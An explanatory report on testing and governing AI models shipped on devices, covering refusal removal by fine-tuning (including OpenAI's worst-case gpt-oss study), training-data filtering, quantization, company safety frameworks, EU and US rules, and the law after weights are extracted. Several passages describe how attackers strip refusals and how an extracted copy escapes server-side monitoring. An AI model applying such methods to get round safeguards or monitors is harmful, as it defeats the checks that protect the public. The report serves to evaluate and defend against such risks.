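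Removing a model's refusals lets testers measure what it can do on questions it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of dangerous questions and gets 60 percent of those answers right, so it answers 3 percent of all the questions correctly. If removing its refusals raises the share it answers to 95 percent and leaves its accuracy unchanged, it answers 57 percent correctly, 54 percentage points more than with the refusals in place.

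This test can mislead if testers remove the model's refusals badly. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports that simple training against refusals often leaves a model that still doesn't fully comply. A tester could mistake that incomplete compliance for a lack of ability. Crude removal can also damage the model, so testers should measure its remaining refusals and its general performance before they trust a low score.

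Retraining shows how much ability an attacker could add. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with downloaded tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. They point out that a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The developer should therefore base its retraining budget on the most capable group that would plausibly want the model. For a phone model, that may be a criminal business, since a government could use something much better. The testers also need to keep the retrained weights isolated, because they will be the most dangerous version of the model yet produced.

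### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it asked two questions, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach what OpenAI calls High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. A model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

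*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and retrained the model with OpenAI's best methods for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

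The researchers trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general performance held up. They also trained it to use a web browser while working on biology questions and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and blocked websites that contained the solutions. They kept the professional-level puzzles and five simulated computer networks for the final test.

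They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High capability. In biology, they also compared the results with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of retraining | Large gains on some tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or none |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others, and similar on outside tests | Never better |
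| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the strongest, by about 3 to 5 points over DeepSeek R1 on outside tests | Not tested |

In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The retrained gpt-oss mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Training on hacking puzzles did little to fix these. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either area, and the company released gpt-oss.

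The simulated attacker was stronger than most real ones would be, which makes the result for absolute capability fairly convincing. The comparison with other open-weight models is less reliable because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could already do with them and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training sets were small and their tools were simple.

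OpenAI's 2025 cybersecurity results are out of date. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, whose developer published the weights in July 2026. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step attack, and the best American models completed 28.5. These tests were different from OpenAI's, but a developer repeating the 2025 study would need harder tests and new comparison models.

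### Later tests by other developers

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company held back the weights of the lighter Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking tasks. Four outside organisations also tested for problems ranging from weapons to self-harm. The company concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

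Thinking Machines used more outside testers than OpenAI did, but it published no scores with this account. It describes training the models to comply with harmful requests, which is a weaker test than training them to be better at causing harm. That may be enough for a model much less capable than the best available, but it doesn't show how much harmful capability a determined attacker could add.

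Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that a Californian start-up launched a version of the model without many of the usual safeguards on 31 August, the same month GLM-5.3 came out. The staged release gave defenders some time to prepare, but it didn't keep the safeguards in place.

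A developer of an on-device model can get the same warning time by hosting the model for selected testers before shipping it. Releasing the app to 1 percent of users would not work, because each of their devices would contain all the weights.

### Marginal risk and many small steps

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is how to evaluate the risks of open models. The reasoning is that if anyone can download a better model for free, withholding a weaker one protects almost nobody and deprives people of its benefits.

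Every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and developers accept any new model that scores no more than 3 points higher. Ten releases could take the score to 70 without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in the gpt-oss study, and Tse and colleagues raise the same problem.

The least cautious developer can also change the baseline for everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The more cautious company can then release a similar model and truthfully say that it adds little to what is already available.

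One response is to set a fixed limit on capability as well. With a limit of 55 in this example, the first five releases would pass and the sixth, at 58, would fail no matter how small its increase over the fifth. Developers' formal capability thresholds work roughly this way.

A second model can make a dangerous ability easier to use, even when somebody else has already published a similar model. Thinking Machines considered this when it asked whether Inkling's accessibility, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use. Critics of fixed limits can still fairly argue, about a single release, that holding back a model above the limit prevents little harm once somebody else has published a similar one.

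A developer could also compare each model with a fixed set of older ones, such as the best open-weight models of two years ago, so that the total increase is visible even if each step was small. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing such trends periodically. They also argue that a society with better defences can tolerate more capable models, so a developer can raise its limit as defences improve. It should not raise the limit just because a competitor has passed it.

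The problem of small steps is less pressing for phone-sized models in areas where much larger open-weight models are far ahead. It matters more for abilities that are useful only in a small, cheap model, because each new phone model could easily become the baseline for the next.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Attackers can undo a model's refusals quickly because the model still contains the knowledge it was trained to withhold. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, a size within the range that Apple now puts on phones.

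The researchers made a list of terms from biology papers relevant to weapons and flagged every document that contained at least two. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training data. In another, they used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents used in the last stage of training and restored the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the model, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

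They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of text over about 10,000 training steps. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so a customer adapting the model for an innocent purpose would be unlikely to restore it by accident.

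O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost $136 at an illustrative $4 per chip per hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study could afford over 7,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text would be harder to get than computing time. Their text came from a research collection that cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

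The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user or search tool put it in the prompt. The researchers reduced this with circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its processing of harmful topics. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers also measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so they couldn't tell how much practical help the models would give.

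Filtering also seems to do little to prevent behaviour that needs no specialist knowledge, such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. For example, a model that can write a real payment reminder can also write a fake one. Kawin Ethayarajh, a professor of applied AI, told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could even make a model "naive" about malicious requests.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet after further training to stop it refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the same reduction. Half of a dataset may still be enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed evidence that how well filtering works depends on how developers do it, and that it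 works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that removing a whole field from the training data also removes useful knowledge. The same biology that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous also helps researchers develop vaccines. The developer of a general-purpose hosted model might reasonably refuse to give that up, but very few people need advanced virology from a model that rewrites their emails, so filtering suits small consumer models unusually well. The Forum also warns that a model may work out the missing knowledge from harmless material, though a small model is probably worse at this.

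Researchers have since tried putting selected abilities into separate modules during the original training, so that a developer can leave a module out of the released model. Tse and colleagues describe this 2026 work as promising only at small scale so far. If the method works on larger models, the developer of a hybrid product could keep the sensitive module on its servers.

### What changes for a quantized, phone-sized model

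The developer should test the exact file it will ship. Quantization can affect both a model's knowledge and its refusals, so a model that refuses reliably at 16 bits per weight needs new tests at 2 bits. Tse and colleagues include quantization among the changes that testers should try when they test a model's safeguards.

For the retraining test, the developer should use the full-precision model too. An attacker with only the 2-bit file can still train a LoRA add-on for it at higher precision. Retraining the full-precision model will usually give a stronger result, so if the retrained model stays within the limits, a retrained 2-bit version probably will too. If only the 2-bit version passes, the developer is relying on damage from rounding that an attacker might partly repair.

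A model such as Apple's Core Advanced also needs tests that use all 20 billion of its parameters, not just the few billion that a phone uses at a time.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* reports that the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards often widens as models grow. Removing a small phone model's refusals should therefore reveal less dangerous ability than removing a large model's.

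But small models are also cheap to retrain and to run many times. Retraining a 3-billion-parameter model on as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used would cost about $60 at the same illustrative price. If a model succeeds at a task in 1 percent of attempts, 300 independent attempts give it about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help an attacker who can tell immediately which one worked, as is often possible in hacking, but they help much less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work. Testers should allow repeated attempts where they are realistic, and give the model documents and web search to make up for what it doesn't know.

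The right comparison model also depends on the harm. Someone planning a biological attack can rent a server and run a far larger open-weight model, so the developer should compare its model with the best open-weight model of any size. A fraudster running thousands of conversations cares about the cost of each one, and a drone has to carry its model on board, so for those uses the fair comparison is with other small models.

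### A worked decision

Imagine a developer that wants to ship a 3-billion-parameter model, at 2 bits per weight, to rewrite and summarise messages. It decides in advance that the model will fail if its score after retraining is above a fixed limit, or more than 5 points above the best comparable open-weight model after the same retraining. These are invented results:

| | Biology problems solved | Hacking tasks completed | Volunteers fooled in simulated scams |
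|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Refusals removed | 19% | 3% | 31% |
| Retrained towards harm | 27% | 6% | 46% |
| Best comparable open-weight model | 61% (any size) | 58% (any size) | 34% (phone-sized) |
| Fixed limit | 50% | 40% | 60% |

The model passes easily on biology and hacking. Its score on scams is below the fixed limit but 12 points above the comparison model's, so the model fails. The developer would have missed this failure if it had tested only the finished product, which fooled 4 percent of the volunteers.

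The developer should check that the 12-point difference between the models isn't due to chance. With 200 volunteers for each model, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 9.5 points, so the true difference could be as small as 2.5 points. With 1,000 for each, the margin would be about 4.3 points, so the true difference would be at least 7.7 points, which is clearly too large.

The developer could move the feature to a server, but it looks for the cause first. It finds that the training data includes thousands of persuasive sales conversations, written by the teacher model, that the feature doesn't need. It trains a new version without them and repeats every test. After retraining, the new model fools 33 percent of 1,000 volunteers, one percentage point below the comparison model. Even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error, it would be only about 3 points above the comparison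 model, so it passes.

The developer ships this version and schedules new tests for six months later, because small models and the methods for retraining them are improving quickly. As Tse and colleagues advise, it will test sooner if it changes the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use. It also leaves a safety margin below its limits at launch, because attackers may later get more out of the same weights than its testers could, and no update will reach extracted copies.

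## Applying safety frameworks and AI regulation to shipped models

A developer isn't entirely free to choose its own limits. The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards and security a model must have, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have added further duties. The people who wrote these rules were mostly thinking of companies that either guard weights on their servers or publish them for anyone to download. A closed model on a customer's phone fits neither case, so depending on the document, a developer would have to keep the model secret, test it as if it were hosted, or work out for itself which rules apply.

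### What each company's framework demands

The main thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could help cause severe harm. Google recommends a security level for each, on a RAND scale that grades defences by how strong an attacker they should stop. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, rates a model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

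| | Capability that triggers weight security | Security for the weights | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Helping groups with low to medium resources cause severe harm with weapons such as biological ones; similar levels for cyberattacks and manipulation | RAND level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals; levels 3 and 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Allowed if Google judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |
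| Meta | Contributing substantially to a catastrophic attack, a mass scam or a loss of human control | Tighter access and protection from theft | Allowed if tested safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" |
| OpenAI | Giving novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, or removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks | Encryption, strictly limited access, constant monitoring and outside audits | Can count as a new deployment that needs a fresh review |

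OpenAI is replacing the text of its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company no longer considers the framework suited to the systems it is building. But OpenAI still used the existing thresholds when it classified its Astra model in September.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and the policy now relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July (Anthropic, 2026). Its thresholds include help with new chemical or biological weapons and a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

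In October 2024, Anthropic planned to limit its own employees' access to model weights under its ASL-3 security standard, which applied to models past certain thresholds. Researchers would get tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Employees who needed access would have to justify it, get approval and use a hardware security key, and their access would be temporary. Decoy weight files would help expose intruders. A company that restricts its employees' access in these ways can't consistently give every customer a permanent copy of the same weights.

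Microsoft's framework, published in February 2025, calls for protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders once a model poses a high risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy. Amazon's framework, published the same month, sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon promises to deploy a model that reaches a threshold only with suitable safeguards. Neither company appears to have written a separate rule for closed models on customers' devices, although Microsoft ships several such models.

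Apple does not appear to have published a comparable framework, even though it puts a 20-billion-parameter model on phones. Its models may well be far from any of these thresholds, but outsiders have no published limit to check them against.

### Which shipped models come within the rules

Most on-device models fall outside these frameworks because they aren't "frontier" models. Google reserves that term for models whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", which rules out Gemini Nano. Google may also check whether a weaker model needs a full assessment, but it doesn't promise to.

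Whether a small model is covered can also depend on how the developer made it. Google counts two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A quantized copy of a frontier model would therefore still be covered, while a student model trained separately on the frontier model's answers would probably count as a new and much weaker model.

OpenAI's framework covers distilled models that show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Under a footnote, a model distilled or quantized from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. This is sensible, since a distilled model seldom exceeds its teacher by much. The exemption does not cover a model distilled from one that has reached the High threshold, so OpenAI would have to consider whether the distilled model had a plausible chance of reaching it too.

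Meta's definition of a frontier model should cover more small models as they improve. A model counts as frontier if Meta trained it with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, or if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also counts if it is likely to match an earlier model that Meta judged capable of contributing to a catastrophe. A phone model could meet that last test years after Meta made that judgment about a large model.

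Models small enough to run on phones may soon reach the thresholds in safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. Phones would run models with similar abilities by September 2027 if very small models trail leading ones by as long as Hassabis estimates, or by August 2028 on Tunguz's slower estimate. Both dates are rough, and hacking ability may be harder to compress into a small model than everyday coding ability. But a company that waits until such a model is ready to ship before it starts writing a rule will be too late.

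### How Meta's categories would misjudge a phone model

Meta's definition of a "closed release" is the only one that clearly fits a closed model on a device. It covers models that are "released widely in Meta products" but whose weights aren't openly available to outside partners. This includes both a model hidden inside a phone app and one on Meta's servers.

Meta then tests both kinds of closed deployment against "adversaries with API-level access", meaning people who can only send the model requests and read its answers. It only considers attackers who retrain the model if it plans to publish the weights or offer customers a fine-tuning service. Someone who extracts the weights from an app can retrain them too, so Meta would be testing the phone model against too weak an attacker.

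The choice of category could change the result. Meta starts its cybersecurity assessment with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and stops there. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

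1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

and the model passes. Suppose that retraining then raises the chance per attempt to 15 percent. The ten-attempt figure becomes 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 percent. Meta would provisionally rate that model as high risk and would not deploy it until harder tests were complete. The same weights could ship immediately as a closed release, but would need more testing as an open one.

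Meta's standard for safeguards has a similar weakness. Its example of acceptable performance for a model above the moderate level is at least 80 percent safe responses on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40 percent when testers use typical tricks to get past the refusals. These scores are useful for judging a hosted model, but they offer little reassurance once the weights have been extracted, because an attacker can then remove the refusals altogether.

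Meta leaves some room to correct this. It says the attackers it considers should be realistic for "the specific deployment context", and its tests of closed models take into account the security that prevents unauthorised access. A careful evaluator could use those passages to justify retraining a phone model before release. But the list of examples supports the opposite conclusion, and a team with a launch date is likely to follow the list.

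### Why a model above a threshold can't ship closed

Each of these frameworks sets a capability level at which the company must protect the weights from theft. No published protection for consumer devices has been shown to stop a skilled owner indefinitely, so a company that follows its own security requirement can't ship a model at that level to the public. None of the frameworks appears to make this restriction explicit.

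Google recommends only security level 2+ for models that reach its first biological threshold, because the groups that would gain most from such a model probably couldn't steal it from Google. This reasoning holds when the model stays in a data centre, but not when it is sold on a phone. Those groups could then buy the phone, or wait for someone more skilled to extract the model and post it online.

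Some of the newest safeguards also work only on a server. According to Constantin, OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, with programs that check the model's internal activity at each token. This adds about 20 percent to the computation, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Someone running an extracted copy would leave the monitor out and avoid the extra computation. If the company's case for releasing a model depends on such monitoring, it doesn't apply to a shipped copy.

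The frameworks contain exceptions. Google can accept weaker security if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", or if similar models elsewhere are no better protected. OpenAI can lower its safeguards after another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but under stricter conditions. It must confirm that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's.

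A developer could use Google's open-release exception for a closed phone model only by arguing that the world would be better off with the weights available to everyone, even though the developer planned to keep them private. Above a threshold, a closed release is therefore harder to justify than an open one, because it lacks many of the usual benefits of publication, such as letting researchers inspect the model and other companies build on it, while the risks would be nearly the same if somebody extracted the file.

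The best counterargument is that Google's security levels are goals that a company may meet in any way that works. If a phone's protected hardware could stop the relevant attackers, the company could ship the model and still comply. This is possible in principle, but the prototypes described earlier don't account for physical attacks. The locked-down hospital machine is a more plausible candidate for complying this way.

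### How much computation brings a model under the law

Legislators mostly use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need special rules. A common estimate for a dense language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^23 operations. The table compares the legal thresholds with that figure:

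| Rule | Threshold in operations | Compared with the phone model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 10^23, as a guideline | 0.4 times | In force |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | 10^25 | 37 times | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 370 times | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | 370 times | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
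| US export control on weights | 10^26 | 370 times | Rescinded in May 2025 |

The phone model's provider therefore has to meet the EU's basic duties, including documentation and a copyright policy, but the model is far below every threshold that would require the provider to secure its weights.

Distillation could add to the compute total. Running a teacher with 100 billion active parameters over all 15 trillion tokens to get its probabilities would take about 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 3 × 10^24. That is eleven times as much as training the student, and would bring the total to a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most developers distil on much less text, but one that distils heavily from a very large teacher should ask its lawyers whether the teacher's compute counts.

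### The EU's code of practice

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that builds its own model into a product has placed that model on the market, just as if it had offered the model through a server. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI has adopted the code, while Meta declined to sign it when it came out in 2025.

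The code's security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to protect a model's weights from theft until they securely delete the weights or release them for public download. The suggested measures include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights and raising an alert if anyone copies them to an unmanaged device. A customer's phone is an unmanaged device, so a developer couldn't follow that advice while shipping the weights on phones.

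The code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download. This covers practically every phone-sized model today, because the best open-weight models are much larger. The exemption makes sense if a thief wants general ability, since they would gain nothing by stealing a less capable model.

The exemption works less well for a model that is weak overall but unusually good at one harmful task. For example, a company could reasonably call the imaginary message-writing model that failed only its scam test inferior and skip the security duty. The exemption also widens whenever somebody publishes a stronger model, without any regulator deciding that the added risk is acceptable.

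It is unclear when a shipped model becomes "publicly available for download". Anyone with a suitable computer can download Gemini Nano by installing Chrome, although Google doesn't offer the file for use elsewhere. If that counts, the security duty ends when the product launches; otherwise, the developer must still protect a file it has sent to millions of people. Nobody has had to settle this yet, because current on-device models are either too small or covered by the exemption.

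A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence can avoid some of the EU's documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers that ship the same weights without such a licence get no exemption, so for small models, EU law gives developers a mild incentive to publish what they ship.

### California, New York and the lapsed export rule

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law doesn't limit what a model can do, so a company whose framework doesn't cover on-device models doesn't violate the law by shipping one.

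The framework has to describe how the company secures "unreleased" model weights. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights", the document lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person.

"Unreleased" could mean that the public can't use the model, or that the public can't get the weights. On the first reading, a closed phone model is released when it ships, and the company no longer has to explain how it protects the file. On the second, the weights are still unreleased, and the company has to explain how it protects the copies on customers' phones. A lawyer could defend either reading. The first fits better with treating a shipped model as public, as long as the company also tests it as a public model before launch.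 The danger is that a company will call the model released when discussing security and closed when discussing tests.

California requires developers to report certain serious incidents, including the theft of a frontier model's weights if it leads to death or injury. Developers don't have to report an extraction on that ground before it has hurt anyone, even though a warning would be most useful then.

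New York's RAISE Act came closer to covering phone models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model, or student, cost more than $5 million in computation to train. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $4 per hour (both illustrative figures), the 3-billion-parameter model would cost about $750,000 to train, so that version would not cover it. Counting the teacher's computation from the heavy-distillation example would raise the cost to about $9 million, which is above the threshold.

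Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. California's definition has no distillation clause, so the final New York text probably doesn't cover a student model trained from newly initialized weights. A developer with a student model that was expensive to train should have a lawyer confirm this before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

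The United States briefly planned to control the export of model weights. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but it exempted published weights. Selling a phone abroad with such a model on it would have counted as exporting the weights, while posting the same weights publicly would not have needed a licence. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, and no general control on weights appears to have replaced it. Sanctions and other export rules still limit where a company can sell its products.

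### A rule for closed models on devices

Shipped models fall into a gap in these frameworks and laws, between models that companies guard and models that they publish. The largest companies' frameworks mostly omit small models, and the laws use thresholds that a phone model is unlikely to reach for years. Where a rule applies to a shipped model, the company can often choose whichever classification requires less work.

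A company can close the gap for its own products without waiting for regulators. This is one possible wording:

1. **Scope.** This rule applies to every model whose usable weights we place on a device that we do not control, whether or not we encrypt them. It applies regardless of the model's size, training computation or origin, and includes distilled and quantized models.
2. **Status.** For every safety decision, we treat such a model as published on the day it ships.
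3. **Testing.** Before shipping, we test the exact weights with their refusals removed and after retraining them towards harm. We give no credit for encryption, licence terms, or filters on the device.
4. **Limit.** We do not ship a model if our safety framework would require us to protect its weights from theft, unless we would also approve publishing the same weights that day.
5. **Comparison.** We may compare the model's risk with that of available open-weight models, but only after giving them the same retraining. A favourable comparison does not override our fixed limits.
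6. **Managed equipment.** We may make an exception for named customers whose machines stay under contract and prove which software they run. Independent testers must first try to extract the weights.
7. **Responsibility.** A named executive outside the product team approves each release in writing. We repeat the tests every six months and after any significant change to the model or its teacher.

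The fourth clause is the most important. It allows a company to keep its weights closed for commercial reasons, but not to treat that secrecy as a reason to consider a dangerous model safe.

The rule will occasionally keep a useful feature on a server for no benefit, because a model that nobody extracts does no more harm than a hosted one. Product teams will therefore object that it is too strict, but it should hold back few features as long as phone models remain well below the thresholds. The corrected message-writing model, for example, would still ship.

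The rule would block the release of a phone-sized model distilled from Astra if the model kept enough of Astra's hacking ability to cross a threshold after retraining. The developer could still host that model, or distill a new one without the ability. A company that has to publish a framework under SB 53 should include the rule there instead of in an internal memo. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its published framework. It is uncertain whether the fines cover promises about small models, but customers and journalists could still hold the company to those promises.

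## What the law can stop after weights are extracted

Suppose a developer ships a closed model with 3 billion weights on a laptop. The laptop's owner breaks the encryption, copies the weights and posts them under a false name on a public download site. A start-up downloads them and builds a paid writing app on the model, without ever having bought the laptop or accepted the developer's licence.

The developer could take legal action against the owner, the site or the start-up. Copyright would be the most useful basis for a claim, because it binds everyone who copies a work, while a contract binds only the people who accepted it. Trade secret law can reach a third party such as the start-up, but only while the weights are still secret, and only if the start-up knew or should have known that someone had obtained them improperly.

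### Copyright in the weights

American copyright protects original works by human authors. The program that runs the model usually qualifies, because people wrote it, but the start-up can run the weights with other software. It is much less clear that the weights have a human author.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. Developers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the value of each weight. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of AI-generated text and pictures. It compares prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the machine determines how to carry them out. It won't register the result unless a person contributed enough creative work. Henderson and Lemley think a developer who selects training data has no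 more direct control over the weights than a user who writes a prompt has over a picture.

They also argue that copyright doesn't cover methods of operation, and that weights are purely functional. McCabe (2026) agrees in *Shadow Derivatives* that weights are functional and not expressive, and argues that companies have found other ways to get exclusive control over what their models learn.

A comparison with ordinary software favours the developer. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it, and the start-up has copied the weights as completely as a software pirate copies a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, and weights are not. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters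 is enough to make a developer the author.

The argument against copyright protection looks stronger for most phone models. Distillation probably strengthens it further, because another model may have written much of the distilled model's training text. A developer whose staff wrote the training examples would have a better claim, although Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright in a training set extends to the model.

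No American court appears to have decided whether copyright protects model weights. Neal & Leroy's *Taking a Closer Look* reports that the Copyright Office reaffirmed its human-authorship rule in January 2025. The Office was addressing what models produce, so applying the rule to the models themselves is still only an analogy.

Courts have paid more attention to the separate question of whether weights infringe the copyright in the works used for training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that a model could contain a copy of a work if people can reliably recover the work from the weights. In July 2026, a Munich court examined a music model's weights for infringement in a case between the German music-rights society GEMA and the AI company Suno. Its ruling is not yet final. If a model contains a copy of a song, the song's owner has a claim against the developer,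 but the developer gains no rights against the start-up.

The developer could try to use this argument by making the model memorise text the developer owns, then claiming that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. Henderson and Lemley think developers are unlikely to try this in court, because the same argument would help the copyright owners who are suing them.

### Breaking the lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law from 1998, makes it illegal to break some digital locks, even without copying what they protect. The text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids getting around a measure that "effectively controls access to a work protected under this title". It also forbids making or distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose.

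Section 1201 prohibits bypassing access controls on works "protected under this title," meaning the title of the US Code that contains the Copyright Act. If the weights have no copyright, decrypting them does not by itself violate section 1201, however much effort the developer put into encrypting them.

If copyright covers the weights, the lock on them doesn't have to be strong for section 1201 to apply. Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* mentions a successful suit in which film studios used section 1201 to stop a website from posting DeCSS, the program that removed the DVD lock. But there has to be some lock, and people who copied Gemini Nano from an ordinary file in Chrome probably didn't circumvent one. Encryption may therefore be worth adding for legal reasons even if a skilled attacker could break it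 in a day.

A developer might try to avoid the ownership problem by encrypting the weights together with the program that runs them. The laptop's owner would then have to unlock a copyrighted work, the program, to reach the weights. This might succeed, but courts have been wary of manufacturers who use section 1201 to control a product instead of a creative work. Lexmark, a printer company, sued the maker of a chip that let other companies' toner cartridges work in its printers. Lexmark lost on appeal in 2004, partly because anyone who bought a printer could read the printer's program without passing the lock.

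Even a successful claim under section 1201 wouldn't apply to the start-up, which downloaded a file that somebody else had unlocked. The developer could sue the laptop's owner, but unless it can prove its actual losses, the law sets damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, which is less than the developer's legal fees for a day.

Section 1201 also has exceptions that a developer should expect researchers to use:

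- **Interoperability.** A lawful user of a program may break a lock solely to make an independently written program work with it.
- **Encryption research.** A researcher may break a lock to study its flaws after lawfully obtaining the copy and making a good-faith effort to get permission.
- **Security testing.** A person may test a computer for security flaws with its owner's authorisation.

These exceptions wouldn't excuse posting the whole model for anyone to use. Under the encryption research exception, for example, a court has to consider whether the researcher shared the results in a way that advanced knowledge or made infringement easier.

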